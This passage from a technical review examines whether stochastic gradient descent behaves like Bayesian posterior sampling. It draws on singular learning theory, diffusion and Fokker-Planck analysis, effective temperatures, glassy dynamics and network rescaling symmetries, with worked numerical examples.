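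The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. When the group drew samples from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the theory as an account of Bayesian learning, at least in a model this small. The group then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour hexagons over pentagons. The runs paused at the same polygons and moved from simple, high-loss solutions towards complex, low-loss ones, but the group never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon. Some runs went from the pentagon to a pentagon variant with the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.062). To leading order, the posterior does not favour that variant over the hexagon at any number of examples.

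Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD jumps from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some number of examples, though not every jump of the posterior has a counterpart in SGD. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis is a form of the qualitative claim, and the missing hexagons are evidence against a much stronger claim for this network.

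*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) is less careful. It goes straight from the free energy formula to the claim that a network in training is trying to minimise its free energy, which the formula does not imply. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is closer to the evidence when it describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to the stages of SGD training. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland, who has done much to popularise the theory, named the connection between Bayesian inference and SGD as the biggest source of doubt about it.

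### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to supply the missing connection. They start with how far the weights move from their initial values. Under ordinary random motion, this distance grows as the square root of time. In their experiments, the weights often moved faster than this early in training and more slowly later, as water does when it seeps through clay and runs into dead ends. They therefore treat late training as diffusion through a porous medium whose pores are the regions of low loss.

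The derivation has four steps.

1. They replace the usual equation for the probability density of the weights with a "fractional" version, in which the rate of change depends on the whole history of the process. This produces slow spreading.
2. They describe the medium with two numbers. The learning coefficient λ measures how much low-loss volume there is, and the spectral dimension d_s measures how quickly SGD spreads through it. A known relation for porous media then says that distance grows like t^(d_s/2λ).
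3. From this they obtain a diffusion coefficient D, which sets how strongly the weights spread when one averages over a chosen length scale ξ. It equals ξ^(2−2λ/d_s).
4. In a steady state the memory term vanishes. If D is constant within a region, the density there is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is the learning rate and L now stands for the loss at each setting of the weights.

The last expression is a Gibbs distribution. The likelihood is exp(−nL), so the steady state is the likelihood tempered with an inverse temperature of γ/(nD). This temperature differs between regions because D depends on λ and d_s. The difference corrects for accessibility, since SGD's runs concentrate in regions it can reach easily. The steady state contains no prior, so getting the full posterior requires multiplying by a prior.

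The weak point is the use of a single number D for noise whose strength differs between directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. They then show that with a small enough learning rate and large enough batches, this noise gets arbitrarily close to noise of equal strength in every direction. But this happens because all of the noise shrinks to zero. If the noise is a hundred times as strong in one direction as in another, that ratio stays the same as both shrink, and these ratios determine the shape of the steady state.

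They measured diffusion in fully connected networks on the MNIST digits, three small language models (1, 15 and 33 million parameters) on a collection of children's stories, and standard image classifiers on a reduced version of ImageNet. The language models were pretrained, and they trained them for another 1,000 steps. For the classifiers, they fitted a new output layer with Adam before switching to SGD.

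| Model | λ (estimated) | Spectral dimension d_s | Growth exponent of distance | Fit (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 | about 1 |

The fits are excellent, but they show only that distance follows a power of time, because the researchers calculated d_s from the growth of the distance itself. Their theory also predicts that d_s is never larger than λ, which is equivalent to an exponent of at most one half. The exponents range from almost one half, the value for ordinary diffusion, in the largest language model to almost zero in ResNet18, where a thousandfold increase in time adds less than 3% to the distance. Neither the power law nor the limit on its exponent involves the posterior.

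Only the crescents test from the previous section does, and its corrected shares of runs matched a Langevin sampler's. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units from 500 random starts, but they started the Langevin sampler from the SGD end points with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. If the posterior had most of its probability in a region that SGD never visited, this test would very likely have missed it.

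The work therefore supports the local weight claim as an approximation, with a temperature that depends on the region. It does not support the global weight claim, since it implies that SGD reaches some regions more easily than their posterior probability warrants. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that the work explains the match between functions that Mingard and colleagues found, but this would need a further argument, because the local weight claim doesn't imply the function claim.

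In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD and to its local steady state "(if it exists)". This caveat matters because their own equations have no steady state if the distance from the start has even a small component that grows steadily with time and nothing bounds the space. They also accept that random errors in the labels could keep probability circulating, which would make the steady state a non-equilibrium one. They leave open how long SGD would take to settle. If a real training run stops well before then, it never reaches the distribution the formula describes.

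### Flat directions can trap SGD

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Guillaume Corlouer tested the connection on models with one or two weights, whose loss landscapes are simple enough to plot. The data are synthetic and Gaussian, and the loss is a polynomial with minima of known degeneracy. Corlouer ran SGD many times from random starting points and compared the endpoints with the posterior at low temperature, which corresponds to a large number of examples. Singular learning theory predicts that, among minima with equal loss, this posterior concentrates at the most degenerate one.

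SGD did something similar in two of the four landscapes. In the first, which had one sharp quadratic minimum and one degenerate minimum, a large enough learning rate drove almost all the runs out of the sharp minimum and into the degenerate one. In the second, a valley led to a more degenerate point. The loss was zero along the valley floor and curved upward on either side. The runs zigzagged along the valley towards the point, slowing as they approached it. Even in these cases, the two distributions had different shapes after a finite time.

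In the other two landscapes SGD got stuck. When both minima were degenerate, no run left the less degenerate one in the time Corlouer simulated, while the posterior moved entirely to the more degenerate one as the number of examples grew. When the valley was degenerate across its width as well as along its length, runs stopped wherever they first reached the floor, even though no ridge was in the way. They stayed spread out along the whole valley, while the posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point.

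The noise explains this. Corlouer shows that near a critical point of these models, where the slope is zero, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian. To leading order, there is therefore no noise to move SGD in a direction with no curvature. Curved directions do have noise, and in the second landscape it pushed runs off the valley floor to places where the slope pointed towards the degenerate point. Runs also escaped more easily from sharper minima, even when the ridge was higher, because the greater curvature brought more noise. This would be odd for a ball in a heat bath.

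When noise is equal in every direction, the weights drift towards flatter places. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied Langevin dynamics when the pull towards zero loss is very strong. One example is a loss of the form a⁴b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. Suppose the weights start on the line b = 0, where λ = 1/2. The valley across this line gets wider as a approaches zero, so random motion pushes the weights towards a = 0 on average. In the limit, they reach the line a = 0, where λ = 1/4, and never leave it.

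Larsson suggests that this could explain why stochastic gradient methods tend to find degenerate solutions that generalise well. But the method doesn't extend directly to noise proportional to the Hessian, which is the kind that trapped Corlouer's runs, and Larsson hasn't proved that the full process converges to the limit. Together the two studies cast doubt on the local weight claim at exactly the minima that singular learning theory is about. Corlouer's landscapes are very different from a network with millions of weights, where points that are flat in every direction may be rare, but they are still counterexamples to any general claim that SGD's end points follow the low-temperature posterior.

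### Doubts about the Bayesian half

So far we have assumed that singular learning theory at least describes Bayesian learning. Watanabe's formula is a theorem about the limit as n goes to infinity for a fixed network. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but doubts that realistic networks are anywhere near that limit.

One reason is that the formula's errors at a finite n can grow very large with the size of the network. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee a correct answer is exponential in some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so this means only that a correct answer isn't guaranteed.

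The other reason is that degeneracy has to be exact. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to zero, the w² term is larger, so the true learning coefficient λ is 1/2. But with fewer than about 100 million examples, the posterior is wide enough for the w⁴ term to dominate, and the posterior behaves as if λ were 1/4. Approximate degeneracies like this are everywhere in a real network, so the exact λ may describe a regime that no data set is large enough to reach.

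Vaintrob gives two examples. One is a network that approximates a large matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The theory works if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In matrices from real networks, the singular values shrink gradually, with no gap. Vaintrob calculates that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong answer even for the rate at which the free energy grows. The other is a network that learns addition modulo a number. Vaintrob cites an analysis, confirmed by experiment, which finds that each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The free energy is then, to first order, a sum over neurons, and no single degenerate point determines it.

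These are serious objections to using the formula for large networks, though Chen and colleagues' polygons show that it can work in small ones. Murfet also told Filan that it remains unclear whether the predicted transitions matter for very large models. Anyone who wants to use the posterior as a stand-in for SGD therefore faces two possible sources of error, because the posterior may differ from SGD and the formula may differ from the posterior.

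### Measuring a network by sampling around it

Researchers also sample from a posterior without assuming anything about how training works. They take a network that SGD has already trained, keep a Langevin sampler close to its weights, and record how much the loss rises as the sampler moves. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) calls the result the network's "local Bayesian model". Its prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. No ordinary Bayesian would choose this prior, because it depends on the outcome of training, but that is harmless when the posterior is used only to measure the trained network.

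The rise in loss gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient:

λ(estimated) = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

With 10,000 examples, an average rise in the loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. One could run the same procedure on weights set by hand, because the estimate describes the loss landscape around the weights, not how they got there. Murfet told Filan that the coefficient is meaningful as a measure of how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whether or not SGD resembles Bayesian inference.

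Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty cells in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. They sampled around the network at different stages of training to measure how its losses responded to changes in the density of filled cells. From these measurements, they predicted that sparser grids would make the rule about connected paths easier to learn. When they retrained the network on data weighted towards sparse grids, it learned the rule faster. Their prediction did not depend on SGD having sampled the network from a posterior.

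The Langevin sampler is itself approximate, which makes the measurements less reliable. Murfet reported accurate estimates of λ for deep linear networks (networks without non-linear units) with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the true values. Nobody knows the true λ for language models. Murfet expects the absolute values of those estimates to be wrong and puts more trust in how they change during training.

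## Does the noise in SGD act like heat?

The gradient noise in ordinary SGD was not designed for sampling. Corlouer's runs got stuck where the noise vanished, which suggests that it differs from heat. The equation for SGD shows exactly when the noise would be equivalent to heat.

### The condition for a Gibbs distribution

In the continuous equation, SGD moves the weights down the slope ∇L and adds noise with covariance (η/S)·C(θ) per unit of time. The probability density p of the weights then follows the Fokker-Planck equation:

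∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇L − (η/2S) ∇·(C p)

J is the probability current. Its first term comes from the slope and its second from the noise. The density stops changing when ∇·J = 0, meaning that as much probability flows into each region as out of it. Equilibrium is stricter and requires J = 0 everywhere.

Suppose first that C is the same everywhere, and try the Gibbs form p ∝ exp(−L/T). As in the Langevin case, its slope is proportional to p∇L, and the current vanishes only if

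C∇L = (2ST/η) ∇L

Multiplying the gradient by C must therefore rescale it by the same number at every point, without changing its direction. If the gradient points in every direction somewhere in the region, then C = cI, which means the noise is equally strong in all directions. The temperature is then T = ηc/(2S). If the energy is the average loss L and the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples. To sample from this posterior without tempering, SGD would also need T = 1/n.

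Even with a single weight, noise that varies from place to place can keep the stationary distribution from being a Gibbs distribution. On a flat stretch of loss, a Gibbs distribution would be uniform. But if the noise variance C is four times as large in the left half of the stretch as in the right, the density p ends up four times as high in the right half, where the noise is weaker, because the probability current vanishes only if C·p is constant.

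### A bowl with two temperatures

Take a loss with two directions, one steep and one shallow:

L = ½(100θ₁² + θ₂²)

Suppose the noise covariance C equals the Hessian, as in Mandt and colleagues' case where data are plentiful and come from the model. Then C is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Let η = 0.001, S = 100 and n = 10,000.

Their formulas give SGD a long-run variance of ηc/(2Sh) in a direction with curvature h and noise variance c, and give the posterior a variance of 1/(nh). Here c = h, so SGD's variance is η/(2S) = 5×10⁻⁶ in both directions.

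| | Steep direction | Shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 100 | 1 |
| SGD's variance | 5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Posterior's variance | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Temperature implied by SGD's variance | 5×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Temperature of the posterior (1/n) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

SGD's effective temperature is five times the posterior's in the steep direction and one-twentieth of it in the shallow one. No tempered posterior fits, because a tempered posterior has a single temperature and these two differ by a factor of 100. In thermal equilibrium, each direction would have the same average energy, T/2, but here the steep direction has a hundred times as much as the shallow one.

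Tuning the learning rate doesn't help, since it changes both temperatures by the same factor. Cutting η to 0.0002 gives the right spread in the steep direction but leaves the shallow direction 100 times too cold. Raising it to 0.02 would warm the shallow direction enough, but each step in the steep direction would then move the weight to the mirror-image point on the other side of the minimum, so it would never settle. Mandt and colleagues use a preconditioning matrix to remove the mismatch between the two temperatures.

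The probability current in this example is zero everywhere, so SGD is in equilibrium in the bowl, with detailed balance, but its distribution is still wrong. Probability circulates in a quadratic bowl only when the noise and the curvature have different axes.

### A free energy for a different loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied what SGD does under unequal noise in general. They assume that the density settles to a unique long-run form ρ and use it to define a potential:

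Φ(θ) = −(η/2S) log ρ(θ)

They then prove that the distribution q of the weights steadily lowers a free energy during training, until it reaches ρ:

F(q) = (average of Φ under q) − (η/2S) × (entropy of q)

The entropy measures how spread out q is. Variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior, minimises the same kind of quantity with the loss in place of Φ. If Φ were the loss and η/2S were 1/n, the minimising q would be the posterior under a flat prior.

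The theorem alone provides very little support for the Bayesian view, despite how the paper's title sounds. Φ is defined as the function that makes SGD's long-run density a Gibbs distribution, so one can write down such a Φ for almost any process that settles. The same paper has a more informative lemma, that Φ equals the loss only if the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the identity. In the two-direction bowl, Φ is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which curves equally in both directions even though the curvature of the loss differs a hundredfold. For more complicated losses, even the lowest points of Φ can differ from those of the loss, so that SGD spends most of its time at places that are not minima of the loss.

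Part of the gradient generally can't be derived from any potential. According to Chaudhari and Soatto, this leftover force drives the weights around loops without changing the free energy. Their derivation assumes that the force has zero divergence, meaning that on its own it neither concentrates nor spreads probability. This is true in a quadratic bowl, but it is only an assumption for a real network. Their most striking illustration, which shows weights circling a saddle point, uses a force field that they wrote down directly. SGD couldn't produce that field because it isn't the gradient of any loss.

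Their measurements of the noise are more convincing. In small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on the CIFAR collections of colour photographs, the rank of C was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so the noise was essentially confined to a small fraction of the directions. The rank is low partly because C is the covariance of n gradients, one per training example, which limits its rank to n − 1. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples therefore has no gradient noise in at least 99% of its directions at any given point, so its noise cannot be equal in every direction, whatever the data.

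The posterior, by contrast, is as wide as the prior in any direction where the loss is flat. Without weight decay, SGD can reproduce that width because a weight in a flat, noiseless direction keeps its random starting value, as in Matthews's result for linear regression. With weight decay, the weight shrinks to zero and the spread disappears.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops by training a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data. They recorded the weights after each pass and discarded the first thousand records. The changes in the weights had extra power at low frequencies, whereas random jitter would have had equal power at all frequencies. The weights also stayed correlated over very long stretches. These results fit circulation, but they also fit a run that was still drifting towards its final state. The full gradient shrank by about a factor of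 three during the run, which suggests some drift.

In *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, Hinczewski, Adhikari and colleagues also find persistent currents in SGD's long-run state, and they find that the effective landscape depends sensitively on whether batches are drawn with or without replacement. Chaudhari and Soatto had said that this choice changes only the temperature. Drawing without replacement uses every example exactly once per pass, so at fixed weights the batches' gradient errors cancel over the pass. The noise is therefore not independent from step to step, although the Fokker-Planck equation requires it to be. If the two ways of drawing batches produce differently shaped distributions, at most one can be the posterior, as with two learning rates. Hinczewski and colleagues propose running a "thermalized" SGD after ordinary training, designed to reach equilibrium and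 so estimate the posterior distribution of the network's predictions.

Physicists measure how far a system is from equilibrium by its rate of entropy production. A film of a system in equilibrium looks the same played backwards. The more easily a viewer could tell which way the film is running, the higher the rate. Huang and Deng describe a high rate early in training, while the network loses its random initial weights, and a steady non-zero rate late in training. They also report an argument that the currents help SGD explore wide valleys.

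### Why circulation alone refutes nothing

The currents don't rule out that SGD samples from a posterior, because a process can keep a distribution fixed without satisfying detailed balance, and some exact samplers are designed to violate it.

Ohzeki (2015), in *Stochastic gradient method with accelerated stochastic dynamics*, did this to Welling and Teh's Langevin sampler in order to make it faster. Let E be minus the log of the posterior. For two weights, the modified forces are

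force on θ₁ = −∂E/∂θ₁ − γ ∂E/∂θ₂

force on θ₂ = −∂E/∂θ₂ + γ ∂E/∂θ₁

The added force, of strength γ, is always at right angles to the slope, so it pushes the weights along the contour lines of E. All points on a contour have the same posterior probability, and the force carries as much probability into any stretch of the contour as out of it. Probability therefore keeps circulating while the density stays exactly equal to the posterior. With this circulation, the starting point also stops affecting the samples sooner.

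Together with the two-direction bowl, this gives all four combinations:

| Process | Detailed balance? | Long-run density is the posterior? |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics at the right temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Ohzeki's sampler | No | Yes |
| SGD in the two-direction bowl | Yes | No |
| SGD in a bowl where noise and curvature have different axes | No | No |

The temperatures in the two-direction bowl, where nothing circulates, differ by a factor of a hundred, which refutes an exact or general version of the local weight claim.

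### Measuring an effective temperature

Even if the noise in SGD isn't thermal, it may have something that works like a temperature. In equilibrium, temperature relates how far a weight fluctuates on its own to how far it moves in response to a small push. By the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, the ratio between the two gives the same temperature whichever quantity one measures and over any length of time. Out of equilibrium, one can still compute this ratio and call it an effective temperature, but it may vary with the quantity and the length of time.

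In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mignacco and Urbani (2021) computed this noise for a single-layer network that separates two clouds of random points in a very high-dimensional space. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the equations for all the weights with a self-consistent equation for one typical weight. For this model, the theory describes SGD exactly at a finite learning rate, without the continuous-time approximation.

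When there are too many points to separate perfectly, the training loss stays positive and SGD keeps moving. The ratio is then essentially constant over time, so a single effective temperature does describe the fluctuations. This temperature rises with the learning rate and is highest when batches contain an intermediate fraction of the data, whereas SGD noise usually decreases as batches grow. Much of this difference probably arises because Mignacco and Urbani's update adds up the gradients in a batch without dividing by the batch size. If each example enters the batch with probability b, the variance of the sum is proportional to b(1 − b), which is largest at b = 1/2.

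When a network has enough weights to separate the training points perfectly, however, the loss reaches zero, every batch then has zero gradient, and SGD stops. The effective temperature falls to zero along with the noise. This case matters more in practice because large networks usually have enough weights. In the limit of small steps, the run ends on the border of the region of perfect solutions, with a nonzero fraction of the training points exactly at the required margin. A posterior that is uniform over the perfect solutions would give that border zero probability. Noisier versions of SGD also ended on the border, but in roomier parts of it, where fewer points were exactly at the margin.

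The constant temperature in the first case is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) points out that an effective temperature has a physical meaning in glasses because their fast and slow motions occur on separate timescales. SGD in this model relaxes quickly and has no such separation, so its effective temperature isn't a true temperature. The model also makes the weights statistically alike, so one number can describe them all. In a real network, curvatures differ by orders of magnitude between directions.

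### Does training last long enough?

Hennick and De Baerdemacker left open how long SGD would take to settle. In a bowl-shaped loss, the effect of the starting point along a direction with curvature h fades after about 1/(ηh) steps. In the earlier example, this takes 10 steps in the steep direction and 1,000 steps, or ten passes through the data, in the shallow one. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 would need a million steps, or 10,000 passes.

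Some training runs have no long-run distribution. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) notes that the weights of a network trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay can grow without limit, because larger weights make its correct answers more confident. It also predicts that small learning rates produce several long-run distributions, each around a different minimum. Raising the learning rate merges these distributions, and lowering it splits them again. When they are separate, a run that starts near one minimum stays near it, so the final distribution depends on the history of training and ergodicity fails. This counts against the global weight claim but not the local one.

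The time SGD takes to cross a ridge also doesn't follow the exponential law for a ball in a heat bath. Huang and Deng report that Mori and others found the relevant quantity for SGD with squared-error loss to be the logarithm of the loss, because the noise weakens as the loss falls. In a simplified case with one weight and noise variance proportional to the loss L, setting the probability current to zero gives a density that is a power of L, whereas Langevin noise would give an exponential. The waiting time then depends on the ratio between the loss at the ridge and the loss at the bottom of the well.

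Suppose one well has a loss of 0.01 at the bottom and 0.11 at the ridge, while another has 0.10 and 0.20. Both ridges rise 0.10 above the bottom, so heat would carry a ball over either in roughly the same time. But the ratio of the loss at the ridge to the loss at the bottom is 11 for the first well and 2 for the second. If the time SGD takes to escape grows as the fifth power of this ratio, leaving the first well takes about 5,000 times as long as leaving the second. SGD therefore stays in a low-loss well much longer than we would expect from the height of the ridge alone.

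High ridges may not be the main obstacle, though. Physicists have long studied glasses, which cool too quickly to reach equilibrium and get stuck. Glasses typically show ageing, which means they change more slowly as time passes. In a stationary state, by contrast, the distance the weights move in the next thousand steps doesn't depend on how long the run has already lasted. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) looked for ageing in networks ranging from a simple one-layer model to ResNet18, which has about 20 million weights, and compared them with a standard mathematical model of a glass.

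They found that the loss first stays roughly constant, then falls slowly while the weights age, and finally approaches zero. In this last stage, the weights stop ageing and diffuse along the bottom of the landscape, though the ResNet18 runs were too short to show this fully. The model glass, by contrast, gets trapped far above its lowest energy and keeps ageing. Ageing also occurred in a network so wide that theory predicts no ridges, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. When they cut that network to 10 hidden units, too few to fit the data, it behaved like a real glass.

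Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, repeated the comparison with about ten thousand small networks. They used Langevin noise for most of the measurements because they considered SGD's noise "highly unphysical". Unlike in a true glass, the relaxation times never diverged at any temperature above zero, and the weights didn't rattle about in one place before breaking free. At low temperatures, the networks aged if they had weight decay or were too small to fit the data. The other networks, which were large enough to fit the data, never aged and diffused across flat plateaus at zero loss.

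Large networks therefore seem to avoid the trapping that keeps glasses out of equilibrium. But a network has to spread over the whole plateau before its distribution can match the posterior, and the large networks in these experiments were still spreading when the measurements ended. With plain SGD, the noise also fades as the loss approaches zero. Mingard and colleagues probably stopped their runs too early for much of this diffusion to occur, so diffusion is unlikely to explain the match they found between functions.

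### How far to trust the equation

All the results based on the Fokker-Planck equation assume small steps. For the two-direction bowl, the discrete updates have an exact solution, so we can calculate the error from this assumption. The exact variance of SGD is η/(S(2 − ηh)), which is 5.3×10⁻⁶ in the steep direction, compared with 5×10⁻⁶ from the continuous equation. The error grows with ηh, and the variance becomes infinite when ηh reaches 2. At the settings used above, the correction is far too small to close a hundredfold gap.

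Larger steps also change the effective loss. For gradient descent on the full data, Huang and Deng give the first correction as (η/4)|∇L|², which penalizes steep places and does not appear in any prior or likelihood. Momentum, which most engineers use, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), where m is the momentum setting. Mignacco and Urbani make the more basic objection that the usual derivation sends the learning rate to zero in the downhill term but keeps it finite in the noise.

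Researchers also dispute whether the kicks are Gaussian. In 2019 Simsekli and others reported that gradient noise has heavy tails, with very large kicks far more common than a Gaussian allows, and modelled it with distributions of infinite variance. Under such noise, the weights sometimes jump straight out of a well, and the escape time depends mainly on the well's width and hardly on its depth. The Fokker-Planck equation would then not describe the weights' motion correctly.

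Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, argue that the heavy tails come from small batches. They prove that the noise has finite variance under mild assumptions about the data, so averages over large batches become Gaussian. The gap between the noise and a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as 1/√S, where S is the batch size, and in their experiments the noise was closer to Gaussian with larger batches. A fixed data set can't produce infinite variance anyway, because it has only finitely many gradients. It is still unclear how heavy the tails are at the batch sizes engineers use. Huang and Deng list other possible causes of heavy tails, including noise that depends on the weights and, in language models, the large number of rare words.

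Whether the noise is Gaussian or heavy-tailed matters less for the Bayesian question than one might expect. Heavy tails would be another way the noise differs from heat, but Gaussian noise alone doesn't make SGD sample from the posterior. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that SGD's long-run distribution deviates from the Gibbs form.

### A case where batch noise does act like heat

The best evidence on the other side comes from a graph-colouring puzzle in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023). Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues assign each node of a graph one of five hidden colours, then draw random edges only between nodes of different colours. An algorithm must recover the hidden colouring from the graph. The energy of a colouring is its number of clashes, meaning edges whose ends have the same colour.

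They compared two algorithms that repeatedly propose a new colour for one random node. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampler that satisfies detailed balance, accepts any change that doesn't add clashes, and accepts one that adds ΔE clashes with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. The SGD-like algorithm has no temperature. It checks a random fraction B of the edges and accepts the change if the number of clashes among them doesn't increase.

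For each B, the group looked for the temperature at which both algorithms levelled off at the same energy. Once that energy matched, the rest of their behaviour did too. With B = 0.92 and T = 0.49, the energy fell along nearly the same curve, and the average time to find the hidden colouring was nearly the same for graphs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes. The ageing at low temperatures also agreed.

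The SGD-like algorithm nevertheless breaks detailed balance. A change that creates one clash and removes none adds one clash in total, as does a change that creates two and removes one, so Metropolis treats them alike at any given temperature. At B = 0.9, the SGD-like algorithm accepts the first change 0.10 times as often as its reverse and the second 0.17 times as often, which correspond to temperatures of 0.43 and 0.57. When Angelini and colleagues averaged over all possible changes, the result was close to the temperature they had found by matching energies, so the deviations seem to largely cancel out.

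This is evidence that batch noise can act like heat even without detailed balance. It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. The nodes of a random graph are statistically alike, so no direction is a hundred times as steep as another, and each batch contained about 90% of the data. The algorithm also doesn't use a gradient. Angelini and colleagues leave problems with continuous variables, which include neural networks, to future work.

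Below a temperature of about 0.454, both algorithms got stuck in colourings almost unrelated to the hidden one. Neither reached the equilibrium distribution, even though the batch noise still closely resembled heat.

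## How network symmetries pull SGD away from the posterior

In the colouring puzzle, batch noise behaved much like heat. But in most neural networks, unlike in the puzzle, one can change the weights continuously without changing the function. Gradient noise is exactly zero along such a change, so SGD cannot spread out along it as the posterior does.

### Different weights, same function

A ReLU unit, the most common kind of hidden unit in image networks, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its input by a positive number λ therefore multiplies its output by λ. This means that multiplying all the weights leading into the unit by λ and dividing all the weights leading out by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden unit has its own rescaling symmetry of this kind, so a network with 1,000 hidden units has at least 1,000 directions in which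 the loss is flat. Whole layers can be rescaled in the same way, by multiplying one layer's weights by λ and dividing the next layer's by λ.

Attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to each other, has the same symmetry for a different reason. It scores a pair of words by multiplying a "query" vector computed from one word with a "key" vector computed from the other. Doubling the matrix that produces the queries and halving the one that produces the keys leaves every score the same.

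Networks also have discrete symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units together with their weights. These don't make SGD deviate from the posterior, because the swapped network has the same posterior probability as the original and SGD is equally likely to reach either from a random start. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) plots the output weights from 10,000 checkpoints of a network with two hidden units, and the main cluster appears twice, as expected. Rescaling also seems to gather some points around the clusters. But the plot uses trained networks to estimate the posterior, so the gathering could come from training rather than the posterior.

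### The law of balance

The simplest network with a rescaling symmetry has two weights, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)². Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. The slope is then wg in the u direction and ug in the w direction, so one SGD step is

u → u − ηwg and w → w − ηug

Squaring both and subtracting gives

u² − w² → (u² − w²)(1 − η²g²)

The terms proportional to g have cancelled. They would have raised the imbalance u² − w² after some batches and lowered it after others. Only the g² term remains, so every batch shrinks the imbalance slightly, provided ηg is small.

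Near the minimum, g averages zero over batches and g² averages C₀/S, where C₀ is the variance of the derivative between single examples. In continuous time, where one step covers η units, this becomes the law of balance of Ziyin, Li and Ueda:

d(u² − w²)/dt = −(η/S) C₀ (u² − w²)

The equation contains no random term, even though u and w themselves keep jittering.

They prove the law for weight vectors of any size:

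d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = −(η/S)(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w)

The matrices C₁ and C₂ describe the gradient noise. The right-hand side is zero when the total gradient noise in u equals the total in w, so SGD balances the noise but not necessarily the sizes of the weights. With only two weights, balancing one also balances the other. When Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units to copy 20 numbers with noisy labels, the noise terms became equal, but the norms of the two layers became only roughly equal.

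### Four fates for one imbalance

Suppose x has variance 1, and y is x plus independent noise of variance 1. The best product is uw = 1, where C₀ = 4. SGD starts at u = 2 and w = 0.5, which is already a minimum but has an imbalance of 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. With η = 0.05 and S = 10, each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²C₀/S = 0.001. After 5,000 steps it has fallen by a factor of e⁵, to about 0.025, with u ≈ 1.006 and w ≈ 0.994. The actual imbalance is a little lower because uw fluctuates around 1, which makes g² slightly larger.

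| | u² − w² after 5,000 steps | u² − w² in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| SGD | about 0.025 | 0 |
| Langevin dynamics without weight decay | 3.75 on average, with a growing spread | spreads without limit |
| Posterior with a Gaussian prior | (does not depend on steps) | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 |

Ziyin, Li and Ueda simulated the first three processes on this loss. After 500 steps, SGD had settled, while the Langevin runs were still diffusing along the curve of equally good solutions.

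The last row assumes a prior variance of 1 for each weight and enough data to fix uw at 1. Every point on the curve uw = 1 then has the same likelihood, so only the prior makes some points more probable than others. The prior favours small u² + w², which is 2 at the balanced point and 4.25 at the starting point, so the preference for balance is mild. About 60% of the posterior probability has an imbalance larger than 1 in either direction, and only about 1% has one smaller than 0.025. Langevin dynamics with the matching weight decay would reproduce this spread. Adding weight decay to SGD only makes the imbalance vanish faster.

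SGD's temperature is therefore zero along the curve and positive across it. Mandt and colleagues assumed positive curvature in every direction, which excludes this case.

### Solving for the whole distribution

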